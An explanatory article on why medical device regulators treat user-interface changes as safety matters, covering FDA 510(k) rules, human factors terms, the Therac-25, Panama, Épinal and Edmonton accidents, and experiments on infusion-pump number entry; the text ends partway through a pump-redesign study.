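# Why medical device rules cover changes to the user interface

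## How a changed screen can harm a patient, and who checks it

A medical device's user interface is everything a person uses to read and control it, including the display, buttons, alarms, labels, packaging and instructions. Makers keep changing these parts after a device goes on sale, often through software updates. Regulators treat such an update as a change to the device itself, because an operator who misreads a screen can give the wrong treatment even when the rest of the device works perfectly. The maker must assess and record every change, and for some it must get a regulator's agreement before releasing the update.

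In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a filing called a 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. FDA explains in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps that this means the new device is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A maker that alters a cleared device may have to file again. In Great Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) audits independent Approved Bodies, which certify devices. Notified bodies do similar work under European Union law.

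### From an alarm message to an injury

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient, usually through a vein, at a rate that a nurse sets. If a clamp or a kink blocks the line, the pump sounds an occlusion alarm. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) includes a hypothetical example in which the maker of a pump replaces its single occlusion alarm with two, one for a blockage upstream (between the bag and the pump) and one for a blockage downstream (between the pump and the patient). *Intravenous smart pump alarms in everyday hospital use* (Nyarko, Giuliano and Vital, 2026) analysed about five million pump alarms from two years of hospital records, and both kinds of occlusion were among the four types that made up most of them. In neonatal intensive care, there were 337 upstream alarms for every 100 infusions started.

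The update seems to have only benefits, since a nurse no longer has to search the whole line. Shared Health, Manitoba's provincial health organisation, gives its staff a flowchart for the downstream alarm. Staff open clamps, look for kinks between the pump and the patient, assess the site where the line enters the body, and restart the pump. If the alarm comes back, they consider raising the pressure at which the pump alarms. Next they open the pump door to check that the tubing sits properly, and then they change the pump.

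Suppose a programmer has attached the two new messages to the wrong sensors. Someone has left a clamp closed near the bag, and the display reads "downstream occlusion". The nurse reasonably acts on that message, checks the patient's side, finds nothing, restarts the pump, hears the alarm again and raises the pressure limit. Meanwhile, nothing from the bag reaches the patient. If the bag holds plain saline, this may do little harm. If it holds a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure and that the body clears within minutes, the patient's blood pressure falls and injury may follow.

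Regulators name each part of this chain and attach duties to those names. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and a *hazardous situation* as a circumstance that exposes people to one. Here the hazard is an interrupted infusion, which FDA's pump guidance classes as a delivery error, along with doses that are too large or too small. The hazardous situation begins when the infusion stops for a patient who depends on the drug. A *critical task* is one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all, and FDA counts compromised medical care as harm. Clearing the line is a critical task for this patient. A *risk control* is any feature that reduces a risk to an acceptable level, such as the occlusion alarm.

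People often misunderstand the term *use error*. FDA's 2016 definition covers an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the maker expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. Device failure must not be the only cause, and the result must be one that caused or could have caused harm. The international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, has a broader definition, which appears in MHRA's *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021). It covers any action or inaction with a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected, whether or not harm was possible. Under either definition, a use error is not necessarily the user's fault, since it can come from a poor match between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings. The standard has a separate term, abnormal use, for recklessness and sabotage.

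The pump example can involve either a malfunction or a use error. A nurse who obeys a message wired to the wrong sensor has made no use error, because the device malfunctioned. A nurse who reads a correct message but takes "upstream" to mean the patient's side has made a use error. The patient's injury is the same in both cases, so the maker has to look for both causes.

FDA revised its human factors guidance on August 3, 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the new definitions follow international standards more closely, with the user interface now defined as the means by which user and device interact, but the process FDA expects manufacturers to follow has hardly changed.

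The last term is *risk*, which ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Much of the argument over interface changes is about what to do when nobody can estimate the probability.

### Why an interface change is a safety matter

A changed screen can harm a patient because operators act on what the device shows them, and the interface is often the risk control itself. Makers cannot measure a failure rate for software faults in advance, and a change that looks small on the screen can alter code that other functions share.

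Nurses cannot see a drug entering a vein, so they rely mostly on the pump's display to know what the patient is getting. FDA describes device use as a cycle in which the user perceives information, interprets it, decides what to do, changes a setting, and reads the device's response. A bad interface can cause an error at any step. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a pump whose screen does not make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, about 154, into a kilogram field will program 2.2 times the intended dose of a drug dosed by weight. On another pump, a warning that the syringe holds too little for the programmed dose ends with "PRESS CONFIRM", and the user cannot tell whether the key confirms the warning or the settings. A third has its "Start Infusion" key beside the "Power"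 key. All three problems can occur in a pump that works exactly as its maker built it.

The list has no counts, so it shows how interfaces go wrong but not how often. FDA says on its *Infusion Pumps* page that many of the reported events relate to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can cause problems directly or contribute to user error.

When an interface changes, its users have already learned the old one, which is less of a problem with a new device. FDA's human factors guidance warns that use error becomes more likely when a device violates users' expectations, and gives the example of an electronic dial that turns the opposite way from the mechanical dials they know. A layout that is easier for new users may therefore be harder for experienced ones, at least for a while. Training and a revised manual are weak remedies because, as FDA points out, users may not have the labelling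 at hand when they need it, and training depends on memory.

The interface can also protect a patient from a hazard that the manufacturer can't remove. Infusion tubes will kink whatever the manufacturer does, and the alarm keeps a kink from becoming an injury, so a change to the alarm changes the patient's protection. FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library* describes a case from 2023. Pumps running some versions of Baxter's software might not alarm for repeated upstream blockages. Baxter wrote new versions to fix this, but hospitals that installed them began to report upstream alarms when nothing was blocking the line. Baxter counted 131 complaints and three serious injuries, with no deaths. The recall covered 22,769 pumps in the United States, and FDA put it in Class I, its most serious category.

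False alarms cause harm by interrupting treatment and wearing out the staff who must answer them. As an interim remedy, Baxter restored the previous software, so hospitals went back to pumps that might fail to sound an alarm and to the precautions Baxter had already issued for them. Baxter had changed the alarm's behaviour rather than its wording, so the case applies most directly to updates that change when an alarm sounds. It shows that repairing one safeguard can create a second hazard, and that the previous version may not be safe either.

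The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate because software does not wear out as hardware does. An engineer can run a thousand motors and estimate how many will fail in a year. A software fault enters during design, exists in every copy, and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions arise. FDA's software guidance calls such failures systematic and says that traditional statistical methods cannot determine their probability.

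For the pump with the swapped messages, the probability of injury is the product of three others: that the released software contains the fault, that a blockage forms upstream while a vital drug is running, and that the nurse fails to find the blockage in time. Hospital records could help estimate how often such blockages form, and a simulation might help estimate how often nurses miss them, although FDA's human factors guidance warns that the probability of a use error is also very difficult to determine. The software fault has no rate to look up, because it is in every copy or in none. When the overall probability cannot be estimated, FDA advises judging the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

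Judging risk by severity alone treats a misreading that might kill one patient in ten million infusions the same as one that might kill one in ten thousand, if nobody can tell them apart beforehand. It also gives mild harms a low rating even when they are frequent. FDA's software guidance includes a laboratory instrument with a motor that becomes too hot to touch during maintenance. The hazard is a minor burn, so however often it happens, it falls below the guidance's threshold of significant harm, which starts at injuries that need professional medical treatment. Severity alone is a crude guide, but it is defensible when there is no sound way to estimate probability.

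Changing one screen can also cause errors on another if the two share code. For example, if one routine draws the text on every screen of a pump, enlarging the type for a single alarm message might push the last digit of a dose off the edge of a different screen, which nobody thought to check. FDA warns in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) that a seemingly insignificant change in code can create very significant problems elsewhere in a program. It adds that the people who maintain software may not be the people who wrote it, which makes side effects harder to foresee.

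The amount of code a change touches is a poor measure of its danger. FDA gives the example of adding a new company logo to the background of every screen, which may require changes to many modules but is unlikely to affect safety. The program's structure matters more, because a change in one module is less likely to disturb another if developers have kept them well separated. Otherwise, developers can find unintended effects only by testing the parts they didn't mean to change, which engineers call regression testing.

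### Two duties that are easy to confuse

For all four reasons, the maker should examine and test every change, however trivial it looks, and keep a record. US rules already require this. FDA's software guidance treats any software modification as a design change, whether the maker calls it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. The maker must review, approve and document the change, and show the records to an FDA investigator on request. Since February 2, 2026, these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems, which sets similar requirements. *Impact of Design on Medical Device Safety* (Miclăuş, Valla and colleagues, 2019) compares the standard's clause on design changes with the older US rule and lists the same work under both: reassessing existing hazards, looking for new ones, and updating the risk file. MHRA also applies its usability guidance to changes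 in the interfaces of existing products, but that guidance is advisory.

The other duty, to obtain premarket review, covers only some changes. In the United States a maker must file a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and it may not sell the changed device until FDA has cleared it. Otherwise it writes down why no filing is necessary and keeps the analysis, which is known as documenting to file. The maker initially makes this decision itself. In one FDA example, splitting the pump's occlusion alarm requires a new 510(k) because the alarm is a risk control against serious harm. In another, a maker enlarges the type on a sterilizer's display without moving any item, and no accident prompted the request. That change is documented to file, but the quality rules still require the maker to review and record it.

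A small change can have large effects, and a fault can go unseen in every copy. These facts justify the maker's own checks, and people who defend advance review often cite them too. They establish that somebody competent must check the update before release, whether or not that is a regulator. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), FDA accepts that for many changes, compliance with the quality system can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness without a new filing. FDA is stricter about infusion pumps and expects most modifications to them to need a new filing.

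The case for advance review depends on claims about both the maker and the reviewer. The claim about the maker is that its internal checks are not reliable enough. This is a reasonable claim, since a company has a commercial interest in shipping and its engineers know their own screens too well to misread them. FDA's validation guidance says that "self-validation is extremely difficult" and that independent evaluation is better where possible, especially for high-risk uses. But it suggests using an outside contractor or employees who took no part in the design, so a company can get an independent evaluation without a filing.

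Outside review is justified only if an official who works largely from the maker's own evidence will catch enough of what the maker missed to be worth the delay. The delay also poses a safety risk, because FDA says that a change meant to reduce a known risk will likely need a new 510(k), and the older screen stays in use while the agency reviews the file. In the pump example, a technician could find the swapped messages in a minute by pinching the tube above the pump and reading the display. A reviewer adds little if the maker ran that test, and otherwise helps only by noticing that it is missing.

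## What accident investigations found

Whether outside review of an interface change is worth the delay depends partly on how interface accidents happen. Investigators have reconstructed four cases in enough detail to show what the operator saw, believed and did. Only the Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents in North America involved a manufacturer's change to its own interface, which it made before installing the first machine. In Panama and in Épinal, France, hospital staff began using existing software in a new way. In Edmonton, Canada, the infusion pump had not changed.

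### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled accelerator that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired about 100 times as much current as it used for electrons at a metal target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength while the turntable was in another position. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 AECL relied mostly on software.

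In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) counted six massive overdoses on the eleven machines in use, based on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. Three patients died of the overdose or its complications. A fourth lost a breast and the use of an arm. A fifth died of cancer but would otherwise have needed a hip replacement. The sixth survived with scarring and a minor disability.

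The convenience change weakened a safety check. An operator set the field size and angles by hand in the treatment room, then typed the prescription and the same settings at a console outside. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets of settings matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so AECL let them press the return key to copy the existing value into each field. A copied value always matches its original, so the check was of little use for those fields.

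On March 21, 1986, at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, an operator set up a man for 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. She typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip, since most of her patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", and showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. A pause meant a minor fault that could be cleared with one key. She had cleared many, so she pressed P to proceed. The machine stopped again with the same message.

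The first burst felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee poured on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The dose, estimated from later simulations, was 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months later.

Once the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the software began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but a misplaced instruction made it check only during the first of several short waits. The operator corrected the letter and returned to the bottom line within the eight seconds. One routine read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Her screen showed the prescription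 she wanted. The dose reading was low because the beam had saturated the chambers that measured it.

The operator could not have learned any of this from the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained it only as "dose input 2", which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The operator's manual did not mention the codes. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

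AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without reproducing the Malfunction 54 message, and the hospital put it back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction while setting up treatment for a man with skin cancer on his face, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator until he could produce the malfunction at will. It occurred only when the correction was typed quickly, so a tester who typed slowly would have missed it. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

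Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in these accidents, and the history of the Therac-20, which had the same software fault, supports this view. At the University of Chicago, students' unusual screen edits blew the machine's fuses as often as three times a week, but independent circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different bug. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip its check of the turntable, and the operator happened to press "set" at that moment. Nobody has established which faults caused the first three accidents. The return key therefore clearly contributed only at Tyler, where it helped an experienced operator work faster than the software could handle.

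The interface had more effect on what happened after the first burst. At Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the display read "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator pressed P four times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults shut the machine down completely. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. A full shutdown would have spared the first Tyler patient his second burst, though the first burst may have been enough to kill him.

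Software errors and missing hardware interlocks were the main causes of the Therac-25 accidents, followed by the user interface. Training made the problem worse by teaching operators to trust the machine. The hospitals' own checks were the least important factor, because the physicist at the Tyler hospital found the calibration correct after the first accident there, and AECL, the manufacturer, told him it knew of no other overdoses.

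### Panama, 2000 to 2001

Radiotherapy staff protect healthy tissue by placing shielding blocks in the beam. At Panama's National Oncology Institute, physicists traced the outline of each block on a tablet, and a planning program made by Multidata calculated how long the beam should stay on. The program could draw dose maps with at most four blocks. When an oncologist asked for maps with five, the physicists at first left out the smallest block, so the patient received a few per cent less than the intended dose. In August 2000 they found that the program accepted several blocks traced as a single shape.

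Radiotherapy staff in Panama traced the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop and the outer edges in a second. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that, in its team's tests, the program gave the right treatment time if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice the right time if both ran clockwise. The screen showed no warning, and the diagram looked the same as for a correct entry. The manual allowed up to four blocks but did not explain how to trace them. Specialists from the MD Anderson Hospital in Houston reproduced the error and suspected that the program was mishandling scattered radiation, but they could not fully explain it.

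Entering blocks this way was also quicker, so the physicists used it for pelvic treatments that needed only four blocks. Patients treated with the miscalculated treatment times received about double the prescribed dose. In November 2000 the oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked for a review of the charts. The physicists found nothing wrong, because they routinely checked only that they had copied the computer's figures correctly and assumed the figures were right. In February 2001 outside auditors tested the program with a single block and found the dose within 2.1% of the prescription. The institute had no written procedure for entering blocks, and nobody told the auditors that the physicists had changed how they entered them. The physicists found the error in March.

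The institute had treated 28 patients this way. By the time the IAEA's team arrived in late May, eight had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

The code calculated a wrong answer from a shape it should have rejected, and the interface displayed a diagram that made the shape look correct. A single hand calculation would have shown that the treatment time was twice what it should have been, but the institute had no rule requiring one. The missing check is the main reason the error lasted seven months. Training mattered less, because the physicists were qualified and were working around a limit the manual barely explained. Workload may also have contributed, since one cobalt machine ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m.

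The users had changed how they entered data. Multidata had not updated the program, which had been in use there since 1993. The IAEA's lessons for manufacturers are that unclear instructions can lead users to try untested methods, and that the screen should warn anyone who departs from the approved steps.

### Épinal, 2004 to 2005

In May 2004 the Jean Monnet hospital in Épinal changed its prostate cancer treatment to make fuller use of planning software it had owned since 2000. Radiotherapists use a wedge to weaken the beam on one side, which protects the rectum and bladder. A static wedge is a piece of metal in the beam, while a dynamic wedge gets the same effect by moving a shutter across the beam. When the hospital switched from static to dynamic wedges, staff had to change a setting so that the software calculated the beam's output for the new technique, but for some patients they didn't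 change it.

In *Résumé du rapport ASN n° 2006 ENSTR 019*, the official investigators, Wack and Lalande (2007), traced the omission to the training. The radiographers had no user guide in French suited to their daily work. Two of them received individual demonstrations, one correct and the other containing the mistake. One then taught two colleagues and the other taught three, and all of them faithfully repeated what they had learned. Wack and Lalande concluded that the radiographers were not responsible. According to *L'éthique médicale en question au procès des surirradiés d'Épinal*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, Wack told the later trial that it all came down to a box that nobody had ticked.

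A metal wedge absorbs part of the beam, so a calculation for one adds exposure to make up the loss. If the machine then uses a dynamic wedge, the patient receives the extra exposure with no metal to absorb it. This fits Wack and Lalande's official account. Bourguignon (2021), in a presentation on the accident, describes the reverse, with treatment planned for dynamic wedges but delivered in static mode. The official account is easier to reconcile with an overdose, which Bourguignon puts at 20 to 30%.

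A separate calculation of the beam's output and a measurement of the dose the patient received should have caught an error of that size. Neither check, as the hospital had set it up, worked with dynamic wedges, and the hospital dropped both rather than adapting them first. It had one radiation physicist, whom it shared with a private clinic.

Wack and Lalande counted 23 overdosed patients, while later accounts give 24. All 23 were injured, and by September 2006 four had died and at least ten had severe complications. GAENA, a French association, gives a later toll of twelve deaths among the 24. Le Quotidien du Médecin also reports a separate error that gave 424 patients 8 to 10% too much radiation. When staff added up each patient's dose, they left out the X-rays taken to check the patient's position. This error has no known connection with the screen.

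Training mattered more in this case than in the other three. Wack and Lalande report no fault in the code, which did the correct calculation for the chosen setting. The interface allowed a setting that did not match the treatment, and they note that the software's ergonomics could not prevent this kind of error. The hospital replaced the program in August 2005. As in Panama, no update from the maker was involved, but the hospital's decision to use a different function affected the staff much as an update would have, because they had to follow unfamiliar steps on a screen they already knew.

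### Edmonton, 2006

The fourth investigation, *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), traces a medication error from the order to the pump. On July 31, 2006, a 43-year-old woman with cancer behind the nose was due to go home with a portable pump containing 5,250 milligrams of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, to run over four days. The report does not name the hospital or the city, but *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, by Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, links the incident to the Alberta Cancer Board, and Medical News Today identifies the hospital as Edmonton's Cross Cancer Institute.

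The doctor's order gave the total dose and the four days but no hourly rate, so the nurse had to work it out. She divided 5,250 milligrams by four days and then by the concentration, 45.57 milligrams per millilitre, and got 28.8, the number of millilitres per day. She left out the last step, dividing by 24 to get 1.2 millilitres per hour. The pharmacy's label seemed to confirm her answer because it gave the 24-hour rate, also 28.8, prominently, with the hourly rate after it in parentheses.

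The pump's menu had an "mL" option that meant millilitres per hour. The nurse entered 28.8. A second nurse stopped to check on her way to another task. She could not find a calculator, so she did the calculation in her head and on paper, and agreed. When a nurse reviewed the program, the pump showed the entries but not how long the infusion would last. At that rate, the bag of about 130 millilitres would run out in about four and a half hours. That evening the patient heard the pump beeping and found the bag empty. The hospital had no antidote, and the patient died on August 22.

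ISMP Canada ranked 16 causes by priority. The first was a drug order that did not give a rate, followed by the complicated calculation and the label. The fifth was that the pump had no dose limits and did not display a duration, and the tenth was its confusing menus. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day infusion of this drug. The pump had no reported malfunction and delivered what the nurses had programmed.

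ISMP Canada also tested whether others would make the same mistake. At an Ontario clinic, nurses who had never used this pump model programmed it from a copy of the label, and they entered wrong data in three of the five completed runs. One nurse entered 28.8 millilitres per hour, reviewed it, and confirmed it again when an assistant playing the second nurse asked. Because the test involved few people, all new to the pump, it cannot give an error rate for trained staff. It does show that other competent nurses could make the Edmonton nurse's mistake with the same label and pump.

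A pharmacist had also miscalculated that week when first reviewing the order, but a technician caught the error because the volume disagreed with the pharmacy computer's figure. The two nurses had only the misleading label to check against, not an independent figure.

The pump still had its original design, and the hospital's pharmacy system had produced the label. After the death, the hospital took the 24-hour rate off its labels and added a brightly coloured label with the figures for the pump. When ISMP Canada's observer later watched a nurse set up a similar infusion, the nurse and the colleague who checked her work used the familiar white label and did not seem to read the new one.

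### What four accidents can prove

The accidents show that a screen, label or menu can lead a trained person to deliver a lethal dose while believing that everything is in order. Investigators reproduced the critical step in three of the cases, which is stronger evidence than testimony. Hager did it at the Tyler keyboard, the IAEA's team did it with the planning program, and an Ontario nurse did it with the pump. Operators rarely had a way to notice the error, and in each case the screen or label gave them a reason to think the treatment was right.

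Accident investigations are much weaker evidence of how much each factor contributed. ISMP Canada's ranking is a panel's judgement, and the weights given here are also judgements. The records also have gaps. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, says that nobody ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information on how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete. In one lawsuit, none of the AECL employees questioned could describe the programmer's education or experience.

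Case reports cannot show how often such accidents happen, though some give enough data to calculate a rate for one hospital. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports that the institute treated 478 patients for pelvic cancers during the months of the error, so the 28 overexposed patients were about 6% of them. At Épinal, the 23 overexposed patients were about 14% of the 167 men who had that treatment in 2004 and 2005. These rates come from hospitals that investigators visited because something had gone wrong. They exclude hospitals that used the same software without harm and those where nobody noticed the harm. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first known accident.

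Some harm may well go unnoticed. Doctors at Yakima considered whether a heating pad had caused one patient's radiation burn. IRSN, France's radiation protection institute, notes that investigators at Épinal found 44 other patients with complications after treatment under a different protocol from the one behind the accident. The hospital's radiotherapists considered these normal side effects, and the investigators could not say whether they were. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by US congressional auditors that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Recall and incident records cover far more devices than accident investigations do, but they also miss harm that nobody notices or reports.

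It is also unclear from these cases whether premarket review would have helped. The Therac-25 itself reached the US market through the 510(k) route. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, and it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion without justification. A reviewer who read it closely could have objected. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, altered the switch assembly and some software, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. FDA did audit these changes, and users returned to normal operation, but Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause of the accident. Staff at Yakima relied on AECL's claim when they ruled out an overdose a few months later.

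FDA's reviewers did better after the Tyler deaths, when they knew where to look. They sent AECL's correction plan back several times, insisted that dose faults shut the machine down fully, and demanded clearer warnings for operators. One reviewer noticed that a table of test results seemed to show the editing fix did not work, but AECL said a technician had filled in the form wrongly. Even so, an FDA division director wrote in February 1987 that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail.

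In the other three cases, regulators had no new version to review, because either the hospitals had made the changes or nothing had changed. Review of the original designs might have helped, but in Panama a reviewer would have had to think of tracing two loops in the same direction. Review would have been more likely to catch the problem with the Edmonton pump, because its "mL" option confused nurses in a one-afternoon trial that the maker could have run before selling any pumps.

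## What controlled experiments on interfaces show

The one-afternoon trial of the Edmonton pump showed that a confusing menu can mislead competent nurses, but it did not compare that menu with a better one. In a controlled experiment, people do the same task on two or more interfaces, and the researchers count errors on each. Much of this research on medical devices is about infusion pumps, and a good deal of that is about entering numbers.

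### Keypads and up-down keys

Most pumps take numbers in one of two ways. On some, the nurse types the digits from left to right on a keypad, as on a calculator. On others, she presses keys that raise or lower the number on the display.

*Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compares a keypad copied from the Graseby 500 pump with up-down keys copied from the Alaris GP. The 22 volunteers used a mouse to click the keys on a screen. After ten practice numbers, each person entered the same 100 numbers, all between 0 and 10, on both interfaces. The analysis covers 18 people, because one had an outlying error rate and three had poor eye-tracking data.

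On average, people confirmed 3.61 wrong numbers on the keypad and 1.56 on the up-down keys. The difference is large, about one standard deviation of the difference between a person's two scores. Keypad errors missed the intended number by 71 on average, compared with less than 1 for the up-down keys, mainly because people left out the decimal point 28 times on the keypad. The up-down design has no decimal point key, so people could not make that error.

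About 70% of the headline difference between the keypad and up-down interfaces came from faults that the experimenters planted. On four of every 100 entries, the program registered one key press twice, as a worn key might. Keypad users failed to notice 1.72 of these four on average, and up-down users 0.28. Without the planted faults, the overall averages are 1.89 for keypad users and 1.28 for up-down users. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well users notice errors than about how often they make them.

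Eye-tracking data may explain why people noticed more on one design. Keypad users looked at the keys for 271 seconds and the display for 26. Up-down users looked at the keys for 186 seconds and the display for 553, because they had to watch the number change. They also took 8.2 seconds per number, compared with 1.65 for keypad users, and Oladimeji and colleagues accept that the slower pace may account for some of the accuracy.

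Two years later, the same researchers ran a larger comparison, *A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2013). They mounted a prototype pump on a pole and had 33 students enter 20 numbers from hospital syringe pump logs on each of five designs.

| Design | Wrong numbers confirmed per person, out of 20 | Seconds per number | Errors of more than a factor of two, all participants |
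|---|---|---|---|
| Number pad | 0.18 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Keys that raise or lower the whole number | 0.42 | 16.4 | 1 |
| A pair of up-down keys for each digit | 0.52 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Arrow keys that move a cursor and change one digit | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dial | 0.70 | 10.7 | 5 |

This time participants made fewer errors with the number pad than with the keys that raise or lower the whole number, which had done better in 2011, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference in errors was between the arrow keys and the dial. Every participant had used a number pad before, while only 15% had used the whole-number keys, so familiarity may explain some of the pad's good results.

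More than half of the unnoticed errors involved a misplaced zero, such as 4.05 for 4.5, and none of those happened on the number pad. Errors on the number pad were rare but large, such as 249 for 24.9. A maker that swaps one design for the other in an update would replace one kind of error with another, and a count of errors alone would not show which is worse for patients.

### How a missed decimal point turns 0.5 into 5

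A pump's software determines how it handles a mistyped number, and makers use very different rules. In *Reducing number entry errors*, Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) typed 1.2.3, a number with an accidental second decimal point, into several devices and programs. The Graseby 3400 pump treated it as 1.3 and the Graseby 500 as 1.2. A Casio calculator converted it to 1.23, and a clinical calculator that ignores decimal points converted it to 123. The Graseby 3400 gives no warning about the extra decimal point. It also resets silently if the user pauses for about four seconds, so the same keystrokes can produce 1.90 or 9.00.

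Suppose a nurse has to set 0.5 millilitres per hour on a keypad. She presses zero, the point and five, but the point key does not register, so the pump stores 5. Most devices display "0." before any input, and the display would normally stay the same after the zero and the point. She can therefore see the error only after the last digit, when the display shows 5 instead of 0.5. If she is watching the keys, as the keypad users in the 2011 study mostly did, she may start the infusion at ten times the intended rate. Thimbleby and Cairns describe a real case in which a patient died after a pump ran at 68 millilitres per hour instead of 6.8. Its decimal key needed more force than the digit keys.

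Careful users can get the same result while correcting a slip. The nurse presses the decimal point twice, notices and presses delete once. Many devices ignore a second decimal point, so delete removes the only one they hold (Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns, 2015, *Unreliable numbers*). She then presses five and gets 5 instead of 0.5. Skilled typists correct such slips almost without thinking, which makes the wrong result easy to miss.

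Thimbleby and Cairns built a number entry screen that blocks some of these errors. It starts empty, shows every key pressed, and checks after each one whether the keys so far could begin a valid number. If the user presses zero and then five, the device beeps and the screen turns red, because the rules allow a leading zero only before a decimal point. If the user enters the decimal point twice, the screen shows both points, and pressing delete once removes the extra one.

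But the check only catches badly formed numbers. If a nurse skips the leading zero and the decimal point key fails, the entry is 5, which is well formed. The number 68 is also well formed, so if a missed decimal point did cause the fatal case, this screen would not have caught the error.

Keys that raise or lower the whole number make it harder to enter 5 instead of 0.5, because there is no decimal point to miss and the nurse would see the display pass 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a separate pair of keys for each digit, she could still press the up key for the wrong digit five times and get 5. A dose limit stops the error if the hospital has set a maximum for that drug between 0.5 and 5. The Edmonton pump had no such limits.

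Thimbleby and Cairns estimated how much their check would help by simulating typing, without human participants. Their programs took numbers from 0.01 to 99.99, introduced slips at rates from 0.5% to 10% per key press, and counted the results that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The check blocked between 33% and 55% of these errors. That share hardly changed with the rate of slips but depended mainly on how often a wrong key ended the entry early, a rate for which they had only an assumed range. Their summary, that the design roughly halves tenfold errors, fits the upper part of the 33% to 55% range.

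A simulated typist also cannot react to the beep. Thimbleby and Cairns suggest that real users might keep pressing keys until the device accepted the entry, giving a valid number but the wrong dose.

Nobody can check the simulation against hospital practice, because pumps log the number they accepted, not the keys the nurse pressed. Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns estimate from their own laboratory work that about 3.5% of keyed numbers are wrong and go unnoticed. That is close to the 2011 keypad figure of 3.61 in 100, but nearly half of the 2011 errors were planted. Applying the 3.5% figure to a hospital ward would be a mistake.

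### Redesigned pumps

A patient-controlled analgesia pump gives a dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. A nurse must first enter the drug's concentration. If the cassette holds 5 milligrams per millilitre and the nurse enters 1, the pump delivers five times the intended dose each time.

The best-known redesign experiment concerns the Abbott Lifecare 4100, a pump that lets patients give themselves doses of painkiller. It accounted for about three quarters of such treatment in the United States, and several patients had reportedly died after staff entered the wrong drug concentration. Kim Vicente, an engineer at the University of Toronto, redesigned the interface with Laura Lin and other colleagues. Their prototype cut the maximum number of screens from 27 to 12, showed users where they were in the programming sequence and made errors easier to undo.

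The group first tested the new interface on twelve student nurses, who did six programming tasks on computer versions of it and the old one. The students were faster on the new interface and found it less taxing. They also made fewer errors, but the evidence for this was weak. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

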